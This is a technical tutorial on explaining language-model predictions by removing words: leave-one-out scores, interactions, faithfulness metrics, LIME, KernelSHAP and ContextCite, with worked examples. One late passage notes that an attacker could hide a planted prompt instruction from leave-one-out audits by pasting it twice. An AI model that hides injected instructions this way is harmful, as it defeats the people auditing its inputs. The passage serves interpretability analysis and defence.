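# Explaining a text model by removing words: leave-one-out, group removal and regression

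## Explaining a prediction by taking words out

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities from text, such as the probability that a film review is positive or that a particular word comes next. It uses millions or billions of numerical weights, and a person cannot tell from looking at them which words of the review mattered. Feature attribution methods answer this question in a limited way by giving each piece of the input an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to one particular output. "Delightful" might get 0.3 and "the" something close to zero.

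The simplest way to score how much a word matters to a prediction is to take it out, run the model again and compare the two outputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods that explain models by removing parts of the input, for images and tabular data as well as text. They say three choices define each method: how it removes things, which model behaviour it explains, and how it turns the results into scores. They trace the reasoning back to Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has some factor with an otherwise identical case that lacks it.

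Removing words tests only which parts of the input caused the model's output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that cause a model to make a statement from passages that merely support it. If a model misreads a sentence in a news article and asserts something false, removing that sentence should change the output, even though nothing in the article supports the assertion. But if the model already had a fact from its training, deleting the paragraph that confirms the fact may change very little.

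The idea came to text from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) tested whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on the background. Their method, which they called occlusion, was to slide a grey square across the photograph and record the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

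In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased one word at a time from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the network gave the correct label a higher likelihood without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence. Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose erasure would change the network's decision, so they were already considering that erasing single words might not be enough. Erasing one word at a time from text is called both occlusion and leave-one-out.

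### Features, masks and value functions

A feature is the unit of text we remove and score. It is normally a word in a short text, but it may be a sentence or a whole document in a longer one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences.

A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one entry per feature, with 1 for a feature that stays and 0 for a feature that goes. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words. The mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) takes out "never" and keeps the rest. It is often handier to name the set of kept words, so write $S$ for that set, $N$ for the set of all $n$ words and $\varnothing$ for the empty set. (Papers differ on this, even closely related ones. In *SPEX* the set $S$ holds the masked words, whereas Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, let it hold the kept ones.)

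One can take a word out by deleting it, as Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) do in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, or by replacing it with a neutral placeholder. Researchers disagree about which method, if either, is a fair way to remove a word.

The value function, $v(S)$, is the single number we read from the model's output when only the words in $S$ remain. Six words allow $2^6 = 64$ masks, and each mask requires one model call, meaning one run of the model on one input. Twenty words allow just over a million masks. Trying every mask is infeasible for most real text, and removal methods differ largely in which masks they try.

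For a classifier, the obvious value function is the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full text. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, use this probability and give a word a positive score if removing it lowers the probability. The usual alternative is the logit, the unbounded score that the model converts into a probability. With two classes, one can take it to be $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5.

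The meaning of a negative score depends on which label is tracked. Li and colleagues tracked the correct label, so their negative scores pick out words that mislead the model. If they had tracked the predicted label, a negative score would only have marked a word that counts against the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. Some interfaces do not expose probabilities. Huang and colleagues used ChatGPT through one of these, so they had the model write down its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and used that as the value function.

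Generated text needs a different approach, because a chatbot's answer is not one of a short list of classes, and a fresh answer to every masked prompt would be hard to compare with the original. The usual solution is to hold the original response fixed and measure how probable it remains. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, sum the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words):

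$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x_S$ is the prompt with only the features in $S$ left, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it, which stay unchanged. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and its log is about −10.5. A positive score means that a feature supports the response, and a negative score means that the feature opposes it.

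Kang and colleagues score a response by its negative log-perplexity, which is the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, so the length of the response matters less. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also score a single statement inside a longer response, using only that statement's tokens.

### Effects that add up and effects that do not

One score per word is a complete summary only if the words act separately. The value function is additive if there are fixed numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ such that, for every mask,

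$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i .$$

In that case each word has the same effect whatever else is in the text, and the effect of removing two words is the sum of their separate effects. Real models sometimes come close to this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a response about the weather in Antarctica that Llama-3-8B, an open language model, wrote from a context of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences seemed to be responsible for nearly all of the response. When the researchers removed random sets of sentences, the results fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two remained, and removing both had about the same effect as adding together the effects of removing each one.

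An interaction is whatever part of a joint effect the separate effects do not account for. For two words it is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is zero when the effects add up. Butler and colleagues call an interaction synergistic when the features together are worth more than the sum of their parts, and redundant when they are worth less because they carry similar information. The *SPEX* sentence is a case of words working together: "never fails" is praise, though neither word is, and masking "never" turns the classifier's verdict from positive to negative.

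Whether two words interact depends partly on the scale of the value function. If two words each add exactly 2 to the logit, starting from a probability of 0.5, one word alone raises the probability to 0.88 and both together raise it to 0.98. The words don't interact on the logit scale. On the probability scale, the word added first appears to add 0.38 and the other 0.10, because probabilities level off near 1. This is one reason Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert probabilities to logits before fitting anything to them.

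Two invented examples are small enough to work through by hand. In both, a sentiment classifier reads a text of two words, and the table gives its probability of "positive" for all four masks. The negation example is "not bad":

| Mask (not, bad) | Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | "not" | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | "bad" | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | "not bad" | 0.7 |

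Each word alone pulls the probability below 0.5, and "bad" does so heavily, yet the pair lifts it to 0.7. The redundancy example is a text with two words of praise, "superb" and "wonderful":

| Mask (superb, wonderful) | Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | "superb" | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | "wonderful" | 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | both | 0.95 |

Either word alone produces most of the increase in the predicted probability, and adding the second increases it only a little more. This is only partly because a probability can't exceed 1. If the logits added up, the two words together would raise it to about 0.99.

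### Testing scores against the model

Scores can look sensible and still misrepresent how the model works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Highlighting "bonehead" as a negative word is plausible to anyone who reads English, but that alone isn't evidence that the model used the word.

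Since nobody has a list of true scores to check against, the standard tests go back to the model and remove more words. DeYoung and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed the two that have lasted best. Let $T$ be the set of the $k$ words with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(T),$$

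where $v$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. That class stays fixed even if the model prefers another one once the words are gone, a point that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes explicit. Say a model gives a review a 0.92 probability of being positive. Without the top three words the probability is 0.55, and with only those three it is 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.37 and sufficiency is 0.04. High is good for comprehensiveness, since it means that the chosen words mattered. Low is good for sufficiency, since it means that they were nearly enough. Either can go below zero. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model grew more confident without its supposedly decisive words, and negative sufficiency that the chosen words alone made it more confident than the full text did.

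Both measures need a value of $k$. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average number of words that human annotators marked as evidence in the dataset. They also report averages over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. They score random rankings for comparison, which is necessary because deleting half a text tends to hurt the prediction whichever half is deleted. On film reviews, the three attribution methods they tried scored between 0.129 and 0.187 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.058 for random rankings. For sufficiency, the methods scored between 0.093 and 0.112, compared with 0.330 for random rankings.

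A cruder test, the decision flip, is whether removing the top-scoring word changes the predicted label. Huang and colleagues count a flip when the model's confidence that a review is positive crosses 0.5, and report how often this happens across sentences. They also report the smallest fraction of words, removed in order of score, that produces a flip, where a lower fraction is better.

Papers use the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency for different formulas, so their scores cannot be compared without checking which formula each paper uses. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some of their attention layers removed, measures both as changes in confidence, much as DeYoung and colleagues did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead defines comprehensiveness as the share of cases in which removing the top words changes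 the predicted label, and sufficiency as the share in which the top words alone preserve it. High sufficiency is therefore good in that paper but bad in *ERASER*.

For generated text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-$k$ log-probability drop, which is the log-probability of the original response given the full context minus its log-probability after the $k$ highest-scoring features are removed. This is comprehensiveness with a different value function, the log-probability of the response. A drop of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means the response has become half as likely.

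The remaining two measures test scores on random masks. One is for surrogate models. A surrogate model is a simple function $\hat v$, often just a weighted sum, that someone has fitted to predict $v(S)$ from the mask. Its $R^2$ is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat v(S) - v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(v(S) - \bar v\big)^2},$$

with $\bar v$ the average of $v$. A perfect surrogate gets 1. One that does no better than guessing the average every time gets 0, and a worse one goes negative. In principle the sums run over all $2^n$ masks. In practice Kang and colleagues use 10,000 random test masks per text, and Butler and colleagues 1,000.

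The other is the linear datamodeling score, which uses a set of random masks. The predicted effect of each mask is the sum of the attribution scores of the features that stay in, and running the model on the mask gives the actual value. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the actual values, which is 1 if they put the masks in the same order. Because only the order counts, a given set of attribution scores gets the same result whether $v$ is a probability, its logit or its log. *TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) introduced the measure for finding out which training examples shaped a model's behaviour. That problem takes more computation, because each mask picks out a subset of the training data and each actual value requires training a model on that subset.

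If a random mask keeps each word of a 20-word sentence with probability one half, it nearly always removes between 5 and 15 words, whereas the decision-flip test removes only one. The same scores can do well on one test and badly on the other.

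## Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out uses only the full text and the masks that remove a single word. The score of a word $w$ in a text $x$ is

$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } w).$$

In mask notation, the score of word $i$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. A 20-word sentence takes 21 model calls, one for the full text and one with each word removed. For long texts, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives a faster way to estimate the scores.

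A positive score means that the word supports the output being tracked, and a negative score means that it counts against that output. A score of zero means only that removing this word from this text doesn't change the output. The model may still have used the word, and most of the trouble with leave-one-out comes from assuming that a zero score means it didn't.

The same formula works for a phrase, a sentence or a retrieved document: one removes a fixed set of words $G$ all at once and takes $v(N) - v(N \setminus G)$. Covert and colleagues describe two similar methods that measure different things. One adds a single word to an empty text, which gives $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. The other trains a new model without the feature, so its score reflects how useful the feature is for the task rather than how much an existing model relies on it.

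### The erasure experiments of 2016

Li and colleagues applied word erasure to three sentiment classifiers: a plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word; an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network retains; and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Their score was a relative change. Write $\ell$ for the negative log-probability of the correct label, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. The score in their tables is then

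$$\frac{\ell_{\text{without } w} - \ell}{\ell},$$

averaged over the test sentences that contain the word. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign.) For the bidirectional LSTM "masterpiece" came top with 104, compared with 32 for the LSTM and 3.3 for the plain network. The researchers concluded that the bidirectional network, which was also the most accurate of the three, was the most sensitive to sentiment words.

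Some of that gap may come from the division. Erasing a word gets a score of about 103 if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.35, but 2.3 if it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. When the network starts with a probability near 1 for the correct label, $\ell$ is tiny and dividing by it can make the score enormous, a problem the plain difference doesn't have.

The negative scores were probably more useful, because they showed where the network went wrong. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", so removing the word reduced $\ell$ by 90%. Other errors came from words that described the plot rather than the film ("shame"), and from sentences such as "i should be enjoying this", where the pleasure is hypothetical.

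Li and colleagues also erased single dimensions of the word vectors, the lists of 50 numbers that represented each word. In one popular set of vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another dimension became dominant. When they removed that one too and retrained, performance did not drop. So a high score shows that a particular trained network relies on a feature, but another network might do equally well without it.

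They also looked for the smallest set of words whose deletion would change the model's decision. The hotel reviews they used averaged 120 words, too many to test every combination, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose which words to delete. This second model earned a reward only if the label changed, and the reward shrank as it deleted more words.

### The case for leave-one-out

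A leave-one-out score is the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on the same text with one word removed. Its main advantage is that it is computed exactly rather than estimated, so there are no random masks to draw, no curve to fit and no sample size to choose. Two people who run it on the same model get the same scores, provided that the model always gives the same output for the same input, which some hosted models don't. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, and on 3% of their control questions it switched between a right and a wrong answer.

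Leave-one-out is also, by definition, the best guide to which single removal matters most. If removing some single word changes a two-class classifier's prediction, then removing the word with the highest leave-one-out score must also change it, because no other single deletion takes the probability of the predicted class lower. Another method can therefore match leave-one-out on the decision-flip test for a single word but can't do better, as long as both use the same value function and the same way of removing words. If the words' effects add up, each score is exactly that word's contribution $a_i$, so a more complicated method would reveal nothing more.

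Leave-one-out scores are often criticised for looking wrong, but they may well describe the model correctly. Wallace and colleagues inserted "terribly" before words such as "wonderful" in 66 positive examples and ranked the words from most negative to most positive. Leave-one-out gave "terribly" an average rank of 1.68, so it was usually the most negative word in a sentence where it meant "very". If the classifier becomes more confident that the review is positive when "terribly" is removed, it was treating the word as evidence of a negative review. A method that hid this would give a more plausible but less faithful explanation.

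Their own remedy was to change the value function from the probability to the share of the most similar training examples that belong to the predicted class, with similarity measured by the network's internal representations. "Terribly" then moved to an average rank of 7.9. The average number of highlighted words also fell from 5.79 to 3.65 in sentences of about 20 words. However, when a review expressed praise in four separate ways, sometimes no word got a significant score, because any three of the four were enough to keep the prediction well supported.

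### What happens when words interact

That failure depends little on the choice of value function, and it appears in both invented examples. In "not bad", removing "not" lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.6. Removing "bad" lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.3. In the text with "superb" and "wonderful", removing either word lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.9, so each scores 0.05.

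| Text | Score of first word | Score of second word | Sum of scores | Drop when both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "superb", "wonderful" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Every number in the table is correct, but the scores are not shares of a total. If they were, removing "not bad" would lower the probability by 0.9, which is impossible from a starting point of 0.7, and the two words of praise would hardly matter.

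To see where the discrepancy comes from, split each score into the word's effect on its own and the interaction. For two words,

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) = \underbrace{v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)}_{\text{effect alone}} + \text{interaction}.$$

In the negation example, the interaction is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7. "Not" alone has an effect of −0.1 and "bad" alone has an effect of −0.4. Adding 0.7 to each gives their scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The sum of the scores therefore counts the interaction twice, although removing both words removes it only once. In the redundancy example, the interaction is 0.95 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.35. Each word alone has an effect of 0.4, and adding −0.35 to each gives scores of 0.05.

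Leave-one-out overcounts words that depend on each other, because removing either one destroys their joint effect, so each is credited with all of it. It undercounts words that repeat each other, because when one is removed, the other still has much the same effect. Switching to logits makes little difference here, since each word of praise then scores about 0.75, while removing both lowers the logit by 2.94.

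The same holds for longer texts. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use an identity that implies the general rule. Let $m(T)$ be the part of the joint effect of a set of words $T$ that its smaller subsets don't account for. For one word this is the effect alone, and for two words it is the interaction. Then

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T),$$

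where the sum runs over every set that contains word $i$. A word's score includes, in full, every interaction that the word takes part in. If five words produce an effect only when all five are present, the sum of the scores counts that effect five times.

Adding one word to an empty text gives the opposite errors. "Not" and "bad" get −0.1 and −0.4, so both appear to count against the verdict they produce together. The two words of praise get 0.4 each, a total of 0.8, although their joint effect is 0.45. Both procedures test each word in only one setting, either with all the other words present or with none of them.

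### Whether a redundant word deserves credit

Arguably, 0.05 is the right score for "superb", because the word adds almost nothing when "wonderful" is in the text. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* with a story about asking the way to a café. Person A tells you to walk two blocks and turn left, person B repeats the advice, and person C tells you to turn right. You turn left. Sengupta and colleagues argue that an explanation should give A most of the credit and B almost none, since B told you nothing new.

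They have practical reasons too. If every repetition earns credit, a user may think that several independent sources supported an answer when the prompt held one source pasted several times. Someone who plants a malicious instruction in a prompt could also make it look more legitimate by repeating it. Their score, RISE, is meant to prevent this. For each unit $C_i$ of a prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage, it takes the conditional mutual information

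$$I(C_i;\, \hat T \mid C_{\setminus i}),$$

which measures how much $C_i$ reduces the uncertainty about the model's output $\hat T$ for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt, $C_{\setminus i}$. Dividing by the total makes the scores add up to 1.

Mutual information is similar to leave-one-out, since both measure what a unit adds to everything else. But mutual information is an average over possible prompts and can't be negative, while a leave-one-out score is for a single text and can be. In practice the two may give nearly the same results. In a test on 30 examples with GPT-2, a small older language model, Sengupta and colleagues report exactly the same averages and standard deviations for RISE as for leaving out one unit at a time. Their argument therefore also supports leave-one-out.

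Exact duplicates are a problem for this argument. If a text contains "superb" twice, and the probability is 0.9 with one copy or both and 0.5 with neither, then each copy scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.4. A real model might respond slightly differently to two copies than to one, so the scores might not be exactly zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove that RISE also gives two identical units a score of zero each.

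But this contradicts the café story, in which A keeps the credit. The formula doesn't depend on who spoke first. A's and B's advice are each redundant given the other's, so both get nothing. C gets nothing either, so the scores leave the left turn unexplained. The paper also states that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, but that can't be true when the new unit is a copy, because A's score was positive before B spoke and is zero afterwards.

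However, an attacker seems able to hide a planted instruction from leave-one-out scores by pasting it twice. If the model obeys the instruction equally well with one copy or two, removing either copy changes nothing, so each scores zero and an auditor who looks only at these scores will miss it. The same problem occurs outside text. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of AI agents in which every agent has an identical clone. The leave-one-out scores collapse because the clone does the work of whichever agent is removed.

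Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, take nearly the opposite view to Sengupta and colleagues. They argue that a passage which supports an answer should keep its score even if the model learned the same fact in training. Their example is a passage of documentation that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model already knows this, the passage scores near zero, because masking it doesn't remove the fact from the model's weights. Trinh and colleagues are right that a user can't distinguish this passage from an irrelevant one by its score. It's less clear that the score is wrong, since the model would have given the same answer without the passage.

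I think of these as disagreements about what credit is for, and they become easier to handle once the claims are separate.

 

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether removing one passage changes an answer, whether removing every statement of the fact changes it, and which statement the model read. One of their documents reports in four places that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The answer can still be found when the first chart is covered, so that chart is unnecessary, but the answer may still depend on the document. Across four models, 41–56% of correct answers survived the removal of one copy but not of all of them. Neither test can establish which copy the model used.

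For exact duplicates, a score of zero is correct for the first question but misleading for the second. Treating the copies as one feature and removing them together fixes this, giving the pair of "superb"s its full score of 0.4. RISE has a group version that does the same.

To remove a group of words, one must first know which words belong to it. "Not bad" is easy to guess because the words are adjacent, but words that repeat each other can be anywhere in a text. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector for repeated facts, and it found only about half of the pages that held a copy. Trying all the groups instead soon requires a lot of computation, since even a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

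## Removing many words at once and fitting a regression

Removing random sets of words avoids having to choose the groups in advance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME runs the model on thousands of copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed, and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a weighted sum with one coefficient per word, and the coefficients serve as attribution scores. Huang and colleagues note that removing several words together lets LIME detect joint effects that single removals miss.

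Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified about 94% of held-out posts correctly. But the high-scoring words in the explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which could not be detected from its accuracy.

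### LIME step by step

The 2016 paper leaves some choices unspecified, and these are set in the Python package lime. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes what the package does with a text.

By default, LIME's package treats each distinct word as one feature, so removing "good" deletes every "good" in the text. This handles exact duplicates, which leave-one-out scores at zero, but it also combines uses of a word that may matter in different ways. According to the documentation, users should treat each position as a separate feature only if the classifier takes word order into account. Language models do, so the default suits them badly. If users change it, the package also replaces removed words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them.

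The package then generates the masks. For each one, it picks how many words to remove, with every number from one up to the whole text equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. In a 20-word text, about one mask in 20 removes a single word, and about as many remove all 20. The default is 5,000 masks, one of which removes nothing, and each needs a model call. Huang and colleagues found this too expensive with ChatGPT and used ten masks per token, which averaged 183 masks per explanation.

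After running the model on every mask, the package gives each mask a weight according to how close it is to the full text. A mask that removes a share $t$ of the words gets the weight

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-t}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The expression $1-\sqrt{1-t}$ is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones. The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Its default is 0.25, which appears in the code as 25 because the package multiplies distances by 100. In a 20-word text, a mask has a weight of 0.99 if it removes one word, 0.50 if it removes 10, 0.14 if it removes 15 and 0.02 if it removes 18.

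The last step is the regression. Write $S_1, \dots, S_M$ for the masks, $b_0$ for a baseline and $b_i$ for the coefficient of word $i$. LIME chooses the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{r=1}^{M} \pi(S_r)\Big(v(S_r) - b_0 - \sum_{i \in S_r} b_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(b).$$

The first part is the weighted squared error of the surrogate's predictions, and the second, $\Omega$, is a penalty that keeps the explanation simple. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the explanation to $K$ words. They chose the words with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They then refitted the regression on the chosen words without a penalty.

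The package uses ridge regression instead, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the default penalty hardly matters when the text has only a few dozen distinct words, because the 5,000 squared errors outweigh it. To keep the explanation short, the package reports at most ten words by default. It first fits all the words, then keeps those with the largest coefficients. If the user asks for six or fewer words, it adds words to the regression one at a time instead.

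### The two small examples again

Two words allow only four masks, so for "not bad" and for "superb" with "wonderful" we can run them all. Give the four masks equal weight and drop the penalty. Each word is then present in two masks and absent from the other two, and its coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" that is

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.7}{2} - \frac{0.5 + 0.1}{2} = 0.25,$$

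and for "bad" it is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. "Superb" and "wonderful" each get 0.925 − 0.7 = 0.225.

| Text | Leave-one-out scores | Regression coefficients | Sum of coefficients | Joint effect | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.25, −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "superb", "wonderful" | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.225, 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Unlike the leave-one-out scores, the coefficients add up to the joint effect. Each coefficient is halfway between the word's effect alone and its leave-one-out score. "Not" lowers the probability by 0.1 when it is the only word and raises it by 0.6 when "bad" is also present, so its coefficient is the average, 0.25. The regression includes half of the interaction in each word's coefficient, while leave-one-out includes all of it in each word's score.

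The regression fits the negation example poorly. An additive surrogate cannot represent an interaction, so its prediction for each of the four masks is off by a quarter of the interaction. For "not bad" the error is 0.175, so the surrogate predicts 0.525 for the full text when the model's output is 0.7. The errors are half as large in the redundancy example, but there the surrogate predicts an impossible probability of 1.04 for the full text.

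Fitting logits instead of probabilities prevents predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1, and raises $R^2$ from 0.77 to 0.89 in the redundancy example. In the negation example, $R^2$ only rises from 0.35 to 0.40. Changing the scale doesn't help much when a word reverses the meaning of its neighbour.

### What a coefficient averages over

With more than two words the same reasoning applies. If every mask has equal weight, the coefficient of word $i$ is

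$$b_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

the average change from adding the word to every possible selection of the other words. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value, after an index of voters' power. Leave-one-out reports just one of these changes, whereas the regression reports their mean.

Interactions change the scores, but the scores don't show which words interact. The word "bad" lowers the probability by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.3 after "not". These effects nearly cancel, so its coefficient is only −0.05 and the word seems unimportant. A classifier with no interaction would have exactly the same coefficients if its four probabilities were 0.325, 0.575, 0.275 and 0.525, so nobody could distinguish the two classifiers using the scores alone.

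The $R^2$ would distinguish the two classifiers, since it is 0.35 for the first and 1 for the second. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the text, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. The lime package returns an $R^2$ with each explanation. A low value is a sign that the additive summary has left something out, but it doesn't show which words are involved.

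Mardaoui and Garreau analyse a rule simple enough to check by hand. It returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains all three words, removing any one of them leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives all three a score of zero.

With all masks weighted equally, "food" gets 0.75, because adding it changes the output unless "about" and "everything" are both already present, as they are in a quarter of the masks. "About" and "everything" each get 0.25, because adding either one changes the output only when the other is present and "food" is not. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a review with 35 distinct words. As their formulas predicted, "food" scored highest, the other two words in the rule scored lower but still stood out, and the remaining words scored close to zero.

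The regression finds the right words here, while leave-one-out finds none. But the scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 don't show that "about" and "everything" work only as a pair, or that "food" makes the pair unnecessary. They also add up to 1.25, although the joint effect is 1. With equal weights, the scores add up to the joint effect in the two-word examples, but they may not in longer texts.

### KernelSHAP: weights that produce Shapley values

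LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) instead derived weights from three properties that scores should have. The first is local accuracy, which requires the baseline and the scores to add up to the model's output on the full text. The equal-weight fit above fails this because it gives 0.525 for "not bad" instead of 0.7. The second is consistency. If a model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every context, the word's score should not go down. The third, missingness, requires only that features absent from the input get a score of zero.

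Lundberg and Lee show that just one set of additive scores has all these properties, the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in a random order, and recording how much the output changes at each word's turn. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

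$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The words in "not bad" can be ordered in two ways. "Not" contributes −0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the same as its regression coefficient. The two methods always agree for two words but can differ for three or more. In the restaurant rule, the Shapley values are 2/3 for "food" and 1/6 for each of the other words, which do add up to 1.

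Twenty words have more than two million million million orders. KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee propose, gets the same values from a regression like LIME's, with no penalty and with the weights

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of words kept. The formula divides by zero for the empty text and for the full text, which means that their weights are infinite and the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. In practice one imposes this as a pair of constraints,

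$$b_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \sum_{i} b_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing),$$

and uses them to eliminate two of the unknowns before fitting the rest.

In the negation example, KernelSHAP's constraints leave the scores the same as in the equal-weight fit but distribute the errors differently. The surrogate correctly predicts 0.5 with both words removed and 0.7 for the full text, but its predictions of 0.75 for "not" alone and 0.45 for "bad" alone are each 0.35 too high. The equal-weight fit was off by 0.175 on all four masks. Local accuracy guarantees that the scores fully account for this one prediction, but it doesn't make them better at predicting the model's output when some of the words are missing.

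An exact result still requires every mask, so for most texts KernelSHAP has to fit a sample of them. An alternative is to sample orders and average directly. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the two approaches on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. It reports that regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately, both for a tree that used all of its 10 features and for one that used 3 out of 100. It also reports that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights distribute non-linear effects quite differently among the features, so the choice of weights affects the explanation.

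### ContextCite: sentences, coin tosses and LASSO

Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted the approach to answers that a language model writes from supplied documents. ContextCite keeps the original response fixed and works as follows:

1. Split the documents into sentences, each of which is one feature.
2. Draw masks uniformly, so that each sentence stays or goes as if on the toss of a coin.
3. For each mask, compute the probability of the original response and convert it to a logit.
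4. Fit the logits with LASSO, giving all masks equal weight, and use the coefficients as scores.

The main change from LIME is that the masks aren't skewed towards nearly complete documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the result a global surrogate because it approximates the response's probability for any selection of sentences, not just selections close to the original.

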